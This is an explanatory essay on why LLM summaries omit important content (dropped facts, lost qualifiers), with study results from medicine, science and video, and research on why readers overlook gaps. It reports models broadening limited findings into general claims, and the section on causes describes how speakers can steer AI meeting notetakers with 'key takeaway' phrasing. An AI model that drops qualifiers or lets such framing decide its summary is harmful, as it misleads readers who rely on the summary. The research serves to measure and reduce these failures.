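# Why readers miss what AI summaries leave out, and interface cues that make omissions noticeable

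## What counts as an omission in a summary

A summary is a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many summaries. Doctors use LLMs to draft consultation notes, scientists to condense papers, and office workers to catch up on meetings they missed. These summaries can mislead by including something the model made up, which is the more familiar worry, or by leaving out a fact or condition the reader needed, even if every sentence is true.

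A summary has to leave out most of its *source* (the document, conversation or set of documents it condenses), so not everything missing from it is a fault. The computer scientist Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of the source, by selecting or generalising, to what is important in it. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) contrasts this with translation, where nearly every word of the original should have a counterpart, so a gap can be presumed an error. The paper also points out that the source of a summary, especially a conversation, usually contains a lot of repetition and useless material. Someone therefore has to decide what a summary should include before missing content can be counted as an omission.

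Sparck Jones thought nobody could decide in general what counts as an omission. She dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion and argued that no one can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose, meaning who will read it, in what situation, and for what use. A summary might help someone find a document, preview it, remember it, or do without it. A missing detail matters little if the reader is about to open the document, but it can matter a great deal if they will only read the summary.

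An *omission* is source content that matters for the reader's purpose but does not appear in the summary. Finding one takes two separate judgements. *Importance* is how strongly a person or model judges that a piece of source content belongs in the summary. *Coverage* is whether, or how fully, the summary expresses that content. *CARE*, a system for checking medical summaries (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), judges both for every sentence of the source and counts a sentence as an omission only if it is important and not covered.

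Source content counts as an omission only if it is both missing from the summary and important. For Bedi and colleagues, one clinician marked up 826 source sentences from 15 conversations between doctors and patients. The summaries did not cover 461 of those sentences, but the clinician considered only 27 of the 461 important. Leaving out the other 434 was an ordinary part of summarising.

### An invented example

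Neither the letter nor the summary below is real. A hospital writes to a patient before a knee operation, and an LLM condenses the letter to this:

> Your left knee replacement is on Tuesday 24 March at 8 a.m., and your test results were satisfactory. Do not eat after midnight the night before, but you may drink water until 6 a.m. Take your blood pressure tablet as usual that morning. You can go home the same day. Call the ward if you develop a fever or a cough before the operation.

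The table gives the full letter, sentence by sentence. The importance column is based on a patient who must prepare for the operation and will not read the letter.

| No. | Sentence in the letter | Important? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you for coming to the pre-operative clinic on 3 March. | No | No |
| 2 | Your left knee replacement is on Tuesday 24 March at 8 a.m. | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Your blood tests and heart tracing were satisfactory. | No | Yes |
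| 4 | You take apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. | No | No |
| 5 | Take your last dose of apixaban on the evening of Saturday 21 March and then stop, because it can cause serious bleeding during surgery. | Yes | No |
| 6 | Take your blood pressure tablet as usual on the morning of the operation. | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Do not eat after midnight the night before, but you may drink water until 6 a.m. | Yes | Yes |
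| 8 | You can go home the same day if an adult can stay with you overnight. | Yes | In part |
| 9 | The car park is behind the main building. | No | No |
| 10 | Call the ward if you develop a fever or a cough before the operation. | Yes | Yes |

The summary reads well and seems complete. It has a line about tablets, so a patient could easily assume that it covers all the instructions about medicines. A patient who relies on it will keep taking apixaban up to the day of surgery.

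Six of the ten sentences are important, and one of the six, sentence 5, is missing altogether. The share of important content omitted is

$$\frac{\text{important sentences not covered}}{\text{important sentences}} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%.$$

Sentence 8 is harder to count because the summary includes the promise of going home but not the condition attached to it. Bedi and colleagues have a model score coverage, and it gives a partly covered sentence half a point. Under that rule, the share missing here rises to 1.5/6, or 25%. A strict reader who counts the whole sentence as missing gets 2/6, or 33%. There is no settled convention. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) reports a similar case, in which the detector flagged the particular foods a patient was avoiding as missing, although the summary mentioned her low-sodium diet. The paper leaves open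 how to grade such an omission.

A percentage like this also doesn't measure how harmful the omissions are. It would still be 17% if the summary had left out the line about fever instead of the line about apixaban. Bedi and colleagues also weight all omissions equally, because their data lack clinically validated weights.

### Important to whom

Sentence 4 counts as unimportant only because of who is reading. The patient already knows about the irregular heartbeat and the apixaban, whereas an anaesthetist new to the case may not. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, puts this dependence into a formula. It treats a text as a collection of small units of meaning and gives each unit the importance

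$$\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{d^{\alpha}}{k^{\beta}}$$

where *d* is the weight of the unit in the source and *k* its weight in what the reader already knows. The exponents α and β set how much each of these matters, and *C* scales the results so that they add up to one. Importance rises with prominence in the source and falls with familiarity.

In a made-up example, every sentence of the letter has the weight *d* = 0.1, and both exponents are one. For the patient, *k* is 0.2 for the familiar sentence 4 and 0.05 for the new instruction in sentence 5. The ratios *d*/*k* are 0.5 and 2, so the instruction is four times as important. For an anaesthetist who knows neither fact, *k* is 0.05 for both sentences, so they are equally important.

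The formula does not specify how to obtain *d*. Peyrard suggests that it could be based on frequency, which many summarising methods have relied on. Sparck Jones likewise expected writers to emphasise and repeat whatever matters. But frequency can be misleading. In the hospital letter, the instruction to stop the drug appears only once, as does the location of the car park. Peyrard also allows *d* to stand for what a unit contributes to the overall meaning. This is closer to what a patient needs, but someone still has to judge that contribution.

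Qualified readers can disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) asked two board-certified clinicians to review 250 sentences that their software had flagged as possible omissions from LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of them as clinically meaningful omissions. Both confirmed 71 of those 141, and they disagreed about the other 70. Peyrard's model also allows for such disagreement. If many units are about equally important, many different summaries are equally good, and it is hard to fault any of them for leaving out a particular unit.

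### Facts, qualifiers and gaps in the source

Sentence 5 shows the simplest kind of omission, a dropped fact. What counts as a fact depends on the material. In *FABLES* (2024), readers of book summaries complained of missing characters, events, relationships and themes, and one found that a summary had left out the main antagonists. In the meeting summaries that *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used for its tests, the missing fact was often a quantity or the reason for a decision.

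Sentence 8 lost something smaller. A *qualifier* is a condition, limit or degree of uncertainty attached to a claim, such as "in adults under 65" or, here, "if an adult can stay with you overnight". Without it, a limited claim becomes a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this change in summaries of scientific papers and distinguished three forms of it:

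- A statement about a stated number or share of people turns into a statement about the whole category. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most of them or all.
- A result in the past tense, which describes the people in one study, moves into the present tense and seems to hold for everyone now.
- A finding turns into advice. That patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefited from a therapy becomes a recommendation to use it.

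Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful. They still use the original text as their standard, because a user who asked only for a summary did not ask for a bolder conclusion.

A summary can mislead by omission even when its figures are correct. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a Google search for the chance of having twins at different ages. The AI-written answer listed rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women of 35 and over, all correctly copied from the cited page. However, those rates applied only to women who had used assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer several embryos at once. The page also gave an even higher rate for women under 35. The answer omitted both the condition and the younger group, so it seemed to confirm the searcher's existing belief that twins become more likely with age. That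 belief is correct for natural pregnancies, but these rates were not evidence for it.

Dropping a qualifier leaves something out and can also make a summary wrong, and researchers classify it differently. Glassman and colleagues call it misrepresentation, which they treat as separate from omission. In the instructions that Bedi and colleagues wrote for checking summaries of scientific articles, a sentence that broadens the scope or increases the certainty of the original counts as only partially supported. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of the checklists that guide LLM judges (language models prompted to check another model's output), includes a check for any gap that makes the rest of a summary misleading. Its examples are a decision without the condition it depended on and an outcome without its later reversal. After a revision added this check and two others, the judge passed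 54.9% of the consistent summaries, down from 78.4%. Rules strict enough to catch misleading gaps can apparently also reject many acceptable summaries.

The invented letter also contains no instruction on when the patient should start taking apixaban again. Most patients would expect to find this in a summary, but a faithful summary could not include it. Its absence is not an omission by the definition above, because the information was never in the source, but it looks the same to someone reading only the summary. Glassman and colleagues had to open the cited page to find out whether the system's answer about twins had left out the younger women or the page had never covered them.

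Comparing a summary with its source cannot reveal a topic that both lack. The checker needs to already have a question about that topic. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) addresses the task of deciding whether a text is sufficient to answer a given question and, if it isn't, identifying what is absent. On ten sets of test questions, its method judged sufficiency correctly between 68% and 89% of the time. People who read a summary to get the gist usually haven't formulated a question, so it is unclear how well the method would work for them.

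### Why a missing sentence is harder to check than a false one

A *hallucination* is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. Suppose the summary of the hospital letter also said "Bring your own crutches." A reader could search the letter for any mention of crutches and find none. The actual summary has five sentences, so checking it for hallucinations takes five such searches, each with a definite end. The reader would probably catch the dropped qualifier too, because a search for "You can go home the same day" would turn up sentence 8, which includes the condition.

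Nothing in the summary leads to sentence 5. As Karkehabadi and colleagues put it, missing information leaves "no output span to inspect". To find the omission, the reader has to decide which of the letter's ten sentences matter and then look for those in the summary. By then the reader has read the whole letter and hardly needs the summary. Lin and colleagues make the same point about hospital records, where a checker for omissions has no fixed list of claims to work through. The records in their study ran to about 580 sentences per stay. The researchers did not measure how many omissions their software had missed, because clinicians would have had to read every record in full.

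Software has the same difficulty. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method can estimate whether a summary reflects a given fact, but someone else has to choose the fact first. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court rulings, describes a summary that correctly reported the Supreme Court's conclusion that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary left out the Court's rebuttal of the lower court's reasoning, an essential part of the ruling, but the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. A person without the ruling at hand would also have had little reason to object, even apart from the general human habit of judging by the information available.

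Designers and researchers have tried four ways to help readers notice omissions. A *claim link* on each statement in the summary takes the reader to the source passage behind it. An *omission flag* is a mark on a source passage, or a note in the summary, showing that something important was left out. A third method keeps the whole source text in view but makes the less important words fainter. In the fourth, software searches the source for omissions so that a person can review a shortlist instead of the full document.

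## What AI summaries drop, how often, and why

How much readers need help noticing omissions depends on how often summaries leave out something important. Published rates range from about 3% to more than 50%. Most come from medicine, and some are based on sentences of a conversation, others on whole notes or details of a scene.

### Scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee ran the largest of these tests, on lost qualifiers in summaries of research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and the rest of full articles. The abstracts came from general science journals such as *Nature* and medical journals such as *The Lancet*. The researchers recorded whether the conclusion of each original and each summary was restricted or took one of their three generalised forms (whole category, present tense or advice). Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were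 twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B reduced this to a claim that the drug is effective and safe for young people with the condition. Its summary omitted the dose, the 26-week duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

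Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion with a plain request and with this accuracy prompt. Twenty of the 100 original abstracts had such a conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
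| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it multiplied their odds by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of generalised summaries rose less than the odds did. For example, ChatGPT-4o went from 65 generalised and 35 restricted summaries to 80 and 20, which raised its odds from about 1.9 to 4 but its share of generalised summaries by less than a quarter.

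Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three GPT and DeepSeek models with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

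This test shows that fluent summaries can routinely drop qualifiers. Its figures are a poor guide to how often any current product does so, because the newest models tested date from early 2025 and results varied very widely between models.

### Medical notes and records

Medical studies of AI summaries mostly count missing facts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two doctors in training checked each summary against the note. They found that 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 42% contained a hallucination. The summaries most often omitted findings from the physical examination, such as a cut and a heart murmur. Others left out scan results, specialist consultations or symptoms, and one didn't mention a concern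 about a Tylenol overdose.

Most of these omissions were minor. A senior emergency physician scored every error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average omission scored 0.67, below the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Two omissions reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke emergency procedure, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. Relying on these summaries would usually not harm a patient, but nothing in the text would show a doctor which ones had dangerous omissions.

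Doctors who tried a summarising tool in their own records system complained far more about missing information than about false information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of patients' past notes. Reviewers sorted the comments and counted 46 about missing information and five about hallucinated or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in one of the source notes. These counts are not error rates, because the physicians commented only on what they noticed. Since omissions are harder to notice, the true imbalance may be larger.

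Omissions can also outnumber inventions when an LLM answers medical questions rather than summarizing. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, describes a study in which LLM responses could cause serious harm in 23% of cases, and omissions made up 76% of those.

The evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, is more mixed. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched every note for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidates, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

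Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. Wrong statements and additions were both more common. The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medicines. In one case, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription without the answer. Another 53 concerned a diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the resulting advice without the diagnosis. Several findings can refer to the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

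Asgari and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences of LLM-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They also judged that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. Fox and colleagues call this the largest sentence-level check of its kind and note that its researchers had ties to a vendor.

### Compared with what doctors write

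Doctors leave things out too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 doctor-written summaries of hospital stays in the Netherlands with GPT-4o's versions. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. The median completeness score was 5 out of 5 for the doctors' summaries and 4.5 for the model's. The model's summaries scored higher for conciseness, and total scores did not differ.

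Twenty of the model's summaries, or 6.8%, scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, and nine lacked part of the plan for further care. These omissions matter because the next doctor may have little other information about the patient. Both raters said they would trust the summary for routine use in 85.3% of the model's cases and 95.5% of the doctors'.

In a British study, however, general practitioners judged GPT-4's summaries of patient records less likely to omit important information than summaries written by other practitioners. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. For each record, one practitioner and GPT-4 followed the same instruction to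 write a summary of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other practitioners rated both summaries with access to the full record.

GPT-4 may have achieved this partly by including more of everything. Raters agreed that the summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings of the practitioners' summaries, but in only 40.5% of ratings of GPT-4's. They also rated the practitioners' summaries higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00. Shemtob and colleagues asked raters for their impression of completeness and did not count omissions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a busy professional's summary is the more complete one. The practitioners took a median of seven minutes to read a record before writing, and a standard British appointment lasts ten minutes.

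### Video and news

To test AI summaries, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno of Georgetown University and the University of Washington made two 25-second animations in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised each video five times. The researchers had listed 19 central details before the comparison, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. The summaries omitted 51.6% of these details on average, The National reports, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision.

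The team also tested how a summary affects memory. In this test, 328 people watched a video and, one or two days later, read a ChatGPT-written summary that named either the correct road sign or a different one. Techno-Science reports that 83.6% of those who read the correct version then identified the sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those who read the false one. This part of the study therefore concerns false details rather than omissions.

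Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier comparison on news that found misrepresentations in 15% of cases for GPT models and 34% for Gemini. These figures can't be compared with omission rates, because a misrepresentation can be a wrong name or date as well as a lost qualifier.

### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Material | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultations | 3.45% | Transcript sentences omitted from the note |
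| Mehri and colleagues | Hospital stays | 6.8% | Summaries with a completeness score of 2 or less out of 5 |
| Fox and colleagues | Consultations | 15.4% | Notes with at least one verified omission |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency visits | 47% | Summaries with at least one relevant omission |
| Sim, Eiger and Kohno | Short videos | 51.6% | Central details omitted |

Much of the spread comes from the unit. A low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per document. In Bedi and colleagues' 15 conversations, the 27 important omissions were only 3.3% of the source sentences, but almost two per conversation. If a summary omits each of *n* source sentences with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it omits at least one is

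$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.033 and 55 sentences, the average length of those conversations, about 84% of summaries would have at least one omission. Real omissions probably cluster in the worst summaries, so the true share would be lower. Even so, a tool with an omission rate of 3% per sentence could be similar in quality to one with a rate of 47% per summary.

The omission rate also depends on the denominator. Counting omissions per transcript sentence lowers the rate because much of a transcript doesn't belong in any note. Sim and her colleagues divided only by central details, all of which a good summary should include.

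Compression explains omissions less than one might expect. A shorter text must leave out more, and GPT-4 cut the emergency notes from about 800 words to 235. But Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which wrote longer summaries of about 370 words, and 50% of them had omissions. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Sim and her colleagues found the highest omission rate of all in summaries that averaged 305 words for 25 seconds of video.

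Reviewers' standards can change a rate more than anything else discussed here. Fox and colleagues tested this on a fifth of their notes by giving the same model the same evidence and changing only the instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors when told to refute each one whenever it could defensibly do so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. There is no answer key for deciding which standard is right. However, the two clinicians reviewed 13 important candidates that the strict reviewers had rejected and considered all 13 genuine, which suggests that the headline figure of 31.3% is low by an ordinary clinician's standard.

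The measured rate of omissions depends especially on how strict the reviewers are. The strict reviewers confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements, which they could check against the transcript. They confirmed only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because confirming one requires deciding whether the note needed the fact. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions. It classed the missing fact as immaterial in 17 cases and as not required in this kind of note in nine. In ten more, it found the fact elsewhere in the note. These are disagreements about importance and coverage, so a reviewer with a lower threshold for either would have reported a higher omission rate.

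In other audits of scribes, which used human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% for Fox and colleagues. Different products may explain part of the gap. But Fox and colleagues also found that 15.4% of notes were affected, close to the 18% that physicians had reported for their own AI-drafted notes in an earlier trial. This similarity could be a coincidence, since those physicians used their own judgement and the two studies covered different consultations.

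The omissions reviewers find also depend on the material they can see. Williams and colleagues' reviewers had the full emergency note and went through it section by section. Mehri and colleagues' raters had two summaries but no patient record, so they would have missed any event that both summaries left out. Mehri and colleagues' 6.8% also includes only seriously incomplete summaries, whereas Williams and colleagues counted any summary with at least one relevant omission.

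### How content gets lost

**Some text never reaches the model.** This cause is well documented. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), including the summary itself. Reviewers counted 27 comments about this and other technical limits. One physician complained that the tool had summarised only two notes; the model never received the others. Newer models accept far more text, and Kahl and colleagues cite 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1.

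A larger limit doesn't help if the software never passes the material to the model. In the Dutch hospital, laboratory results and scans reached GPT-4o only if someone had mentioned them in a clinical note. This may explain why seven of the 20 least complete summaries lacked diagnostic information, although the missing results could have been in the notes. The same risk presumably applies to an office document if the software extracts the main text but skips footnotes, comments or charts, leaving the model to write a smooth summary of an incomplete document.

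**The model uses a long text unevenly.** Content can have little influence on the summary because of its position in the text, even when the model receives it. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025), an essay on how people can influence AI meeting notes, describes summarisers as relying too heavily on early content. Kahl and colleagues caution that a bigger input limit can confuse a model. Neither source tests what happens when the same fact moves from the beginning of a document to the middle, so this cause is an inference for the omissions described here. It also cannot explain all of them, because models dropped relevant facts from 800-word notes and qualifiers from single abstracts.

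**The summary has to be short.** A 100-word summary of ten consultations has ten words for each, so some detail is lost. It is less certain that a length limit pushes out *important* content, though the Dutch summaries suggest it might. The model's versions averaged 124 words and never exceeded 176, however complicated the stay, while the doctors' ranged from 40 to 966. A model that gives every patient about the same space will probably lose most from the complicated cases, but Mehri and colleagues did not vary the length to test this.

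Two results show that length limits are not the only cause of omissions. In Shemtob and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 and the practitioners had the same 100-word limit but differed in how much they seemed to omit. Sim and her colleagues set a minimum length instead. According to Volný's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, their prompt asked for everything essential in at least 300 words, which left plenty of room to mention the collision. Some summaries stated that there was no pedestrian, so the models may have failed to detect the event.

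**The model ranks the wrong things as important.** The missing kidney transplant tests are a clear example. The fact was in a note that the tool summarised, and a physician considered it important, but why the model left it out is harder to establish. Schneier on Security argues that meeting summarisers favour remarks that already resemble a summary. A speaker can exploit this by calling a point a "key takeaway" or an "action item", keeping it short and repeating it. An objection that a colleague raises once, late and without such a label is less likely to appear in the summary. The essay cites research on earlier summarising models as evidence of this preference and gives no rate for current meeting tools.

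The output format can also influence what a summary leaves out. In Fox and colleagues' census, all 53 findings about dropped diagnoses came from one of the three scribes, and they occurred in both of its note templates. The researchers infer that the product's note format is responsible. That fits the pattern well, since the other two scribes processed the same consultations, but the researchers could not inspect the product's internal instructions.

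Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that chatbots drop qualifiers because of how companies train them. Human raters score sample answers during training, and if they prefer confident, widely applicable answers, the model learns to leave out hedges and limits. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this. Their only supporting evidence is one model, ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview and generalised less than most of the other recent models. They are even more tentative in explaining the effect of the accuracy prompt, which they compare to telling a person not to think of a pink elephant.

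They did show that lowering a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Summaries can still omit facts at a temperature of 0, as they did in the studies by Williams and colleagues and by Mehri and colleagues.

**The instructions name no reader or purpose.** Without a purpose, the model has to fall back on a general idea of what matters, which Sparck Jones called an illusion. The tool in Kahl and colleagues' study used one fixed prompt for both emergency physicians and family doctors, who look for different things in a patient's history. Kahl and colleagues think this probably contributed to the omissions, but they did not try a second prompt. The Dutch tool also used a single prompt, for 16 departments, and its completeness scores were fairly similar across them. But that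 prompt did specify the clinical audience, so the result is only weak evidence about prompts that name no reader.

Shemtob and colleagues told GPT-4 that its summary was for a clinician about to see the patient, and the model did well at avoiding omissions. They chose that wording after trying six prompts because it gave more usable and consistent summaries. To directly test whether naming the reader reduces omissions, researchers could give a model the same records with and without a named reader and count the important omissions in each set of summaries.

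## Why readers do not notice a missing detail

People tend to judge from the information they have without allowing for what is missing, a tendency psychologists call *omission neglect*. They documented it in shoppers long before anyone used an LLM to summarise a document. Product descriptions, like summaries, present a selection of facts in a form that looks complete.

### Confident judgements from partial descriptions

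In a 1991 experiment, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Sansone gave people favourable information about how a bicycle rode and handled, but nothing about its durability. They asked some participants to judge its durability immediately and others a week later. Those who answered after a week rated the bicycle more durable and were more confident in their rating. By then they remembered less of the description and did not realise that it had never covered durability.

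People often don't moderate their judgements or hold them less firmly when they have less information, although they should. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), a study of when shoppers notice missing information, describes two reasons for this. People may never think of the missing attribute, so it plays no part in their judgement. Or they may guess it from what they do know, for example by assuming that a beautiful product must also work well. Such guesses make them more certain and lead them to overrate the facts they have.

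Either reason could mislead the patient in the invented hospital letter. A patient who doesn't think about apixaban has no reason to notice that the summary doesn't cover it. A patient who does think about it may see the instruction to take the blood pressure tablet as usual and assume the same goes for the other tablets. The second patient is arguably worse off, because the summary seems to have answered their question.

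Fluent writing probably makes both mistakes more likely. People tend to take in the overall impression of a description before its separate features, so a missing feature is harder to spot. A form would show the gap as an empty box marked "blood thinners", but when an LLM leaves out a sentence, it writes the remaining ones to follow on smoothly, with no visible gap.

The bicycle experiment also suggests the problem can get worse after reading. Someone who reads a meeting summary on Monday and orders equipment on Friday may not remember whether the summary mentioned a spending limit, and may then assume there wasn't one.

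### Learning from what is absent

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of a cue than from its absence. Jenkins and Sainsbury demonstrated this *feature-positive effect* in pigeons in the late 1960s. The birds saw two displays that were identical except for a small mark on one of them. They learned to tell the displays apart when pecking the marked one brought food, but mostly kept pecking at both when the food came from pecking the unmarked one. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found a similar effect in adults who had to work out what distinguished some groups of symbols from others. The rule was much harder for them to discover when it depended on a missing symbol.

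In both versions of the task, the mark perfectly predicts which display brings food, so the difficulty lies in using an absence as a clue.

*The influence of positive affect* also cites a similar imbalance in vision as a reason why people miss absent features. Treisman and Souther (1985) found that a circle with a line through it stands out immediately among plain circles, but people have to search for a plain circle among circles with lines. Finding an omission is like the second, slower task because the reader is also looking for something that is missing.

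The feature-positive effect could also distort what people learn about a summarising tool over months of use. A reader who catches an invented fact can remember it and may check more carefully next time, but an omission usually goes unnoticed. The reader could therefore learn roughly how often the tool invents things while learning almost nothing about how often it leaves things out. This extrapolates from simple laboratory tasks, but it would help explain why hallucinations are a more familiar worry than omissions.

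### Feeling well informed with half the facts

Most experiments on omission neglect concern products, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people who read a partial account of a situation feel less well informed than people who read a full one (*The illusion of information adequacy*). Their example is a driver who honks at a car waiting at a stop sign. The driver thinks the situation is clear but can't see the mother pushing a stroller across the road in front of the other car.

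In one experiment, 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. They then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The other two groups each read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

| Article | Recommended merging | Felt competence to decide (0 to 1) |
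|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% | 0.81 |
| Arguments for merging only | about 88% | 0.81 |
| Arguments for staying separate only | about 23% | 0.80 |

The missing arguments changed people's recommendations a great deal but had no effect on how well informed they felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, readers of the full and partial articles gave the same average rating for how adequate their information was (difference 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). Readers of a partial article were more confident that their recommendation was the best one (0.71 compared with 0.65). All groups thought that most other people would make the same choice.

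Some of the people with partial articles then read a second article with the other side's arguments, and their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to persist, and about two thirds of these readers did keep their original recommendation. But as a group, their final recommendations were indistinguishable from those of people who had read everything at once. People can therefore still change their minds if they get the missing information later, at least on a subject they had no prior opinion about.

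One objection is that these readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing, so it was reasonable for them to feel well informed. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that people are often in the same position in real life. The objection matters more for summaries, because anyone who reads something labelled "summary" knows that the writer left things out and can often open the source. That knowledge might weaken the illusion, but it might also have little effect, since readers can know that a summary omits something without suspecting that it omits something important.

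The articles were also completely one-sided, whereas an AI summary usually drops material from several parts of a document. Summaries that drop qualifiers are more like those articles. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, summaries often broadened limited findings, so the missing conditions would all have made the reader more cautious.

The participants did not think they knew everything. When asked whether they still had questions about the school, all groups averaged near the middle of the scale. They also said they would be fairly curious to read a second article, with an average of 0.70. So people can feel ready to decide while accepting that they still have questions. A summary tool might be able to use that curiosity, although saying you would read another article about an imaginary school takes much less effort than reading it.

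### What helps people notice gaps

Omission neglect is not inevitable. Experiments have found several conditions in which people become more sensitive to missing information.

**Knowing the subject.** Experts on a type of product are more likely to notice when its description omits something important, because they know what it should include. An anaesthetist reading the summary of the hospital letter would probably look for the instruction about blood thinners without prompting. The patient, who most needs that instruction, is much less likely to know that it should be there.

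Kardes and colleagues (2006) had people rate the importance of attributes, including some that the product description left out, before judging the product. This made them more sensitive to omissions and their judgements more moderate. The patient could do something similar by writing down "date, food, tablets, getting home" before reading the summary. But only the more specific "each of my tablets" would expose the gap, and the patient would need some knowledge to write that.

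**Comparing descriptions.** People are less likely to notice missing attributes when they judge a product on its own. They notice more easily that a description omits battery life when a second product's description includes it. Gunasti and Ross (2009) made the gaps explicit by showing participants a table in which each product lacked an attribute. These participants were less certain of their choice than participants who saw a complete table, and more of them postponed it. Someone reading a single AI summary usually has neither a fuller version to compare it with nor a table with empty cells.

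Walters and colleagues (2017) found that prompting people to consider what they didn't know reduced their confidence. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that people list their remaining questions before making a judgement, but they did not test this.

Mood can also affect whether readers notice a missing detail. In the first experiment of *The influence of positive affect*, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant words, such as "joy" and "kittens", or neutral ones, such as "pencil". They then read an advertisement listing four good points of a pen. The pleasant-word group's interest in buying the pen was 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. This group also gave ratings 0.8 points lower to four attributes the advertisement hadn't mentioned, such as non-smear ink, but the two groups' ratings of the four advertised attributes did not differ. The study's explanation is that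 a good mood makes people think in more detail or recall more of what they know about such products.

The exact numbers are not very reliable because they come from only 39 students. A later experiment in the same study is more useful because it compared complete and incomplete descriptions. A good mood lowered product ratings only when important information was missing, which suggests that participants were responding to the omission rather than just being more critical.

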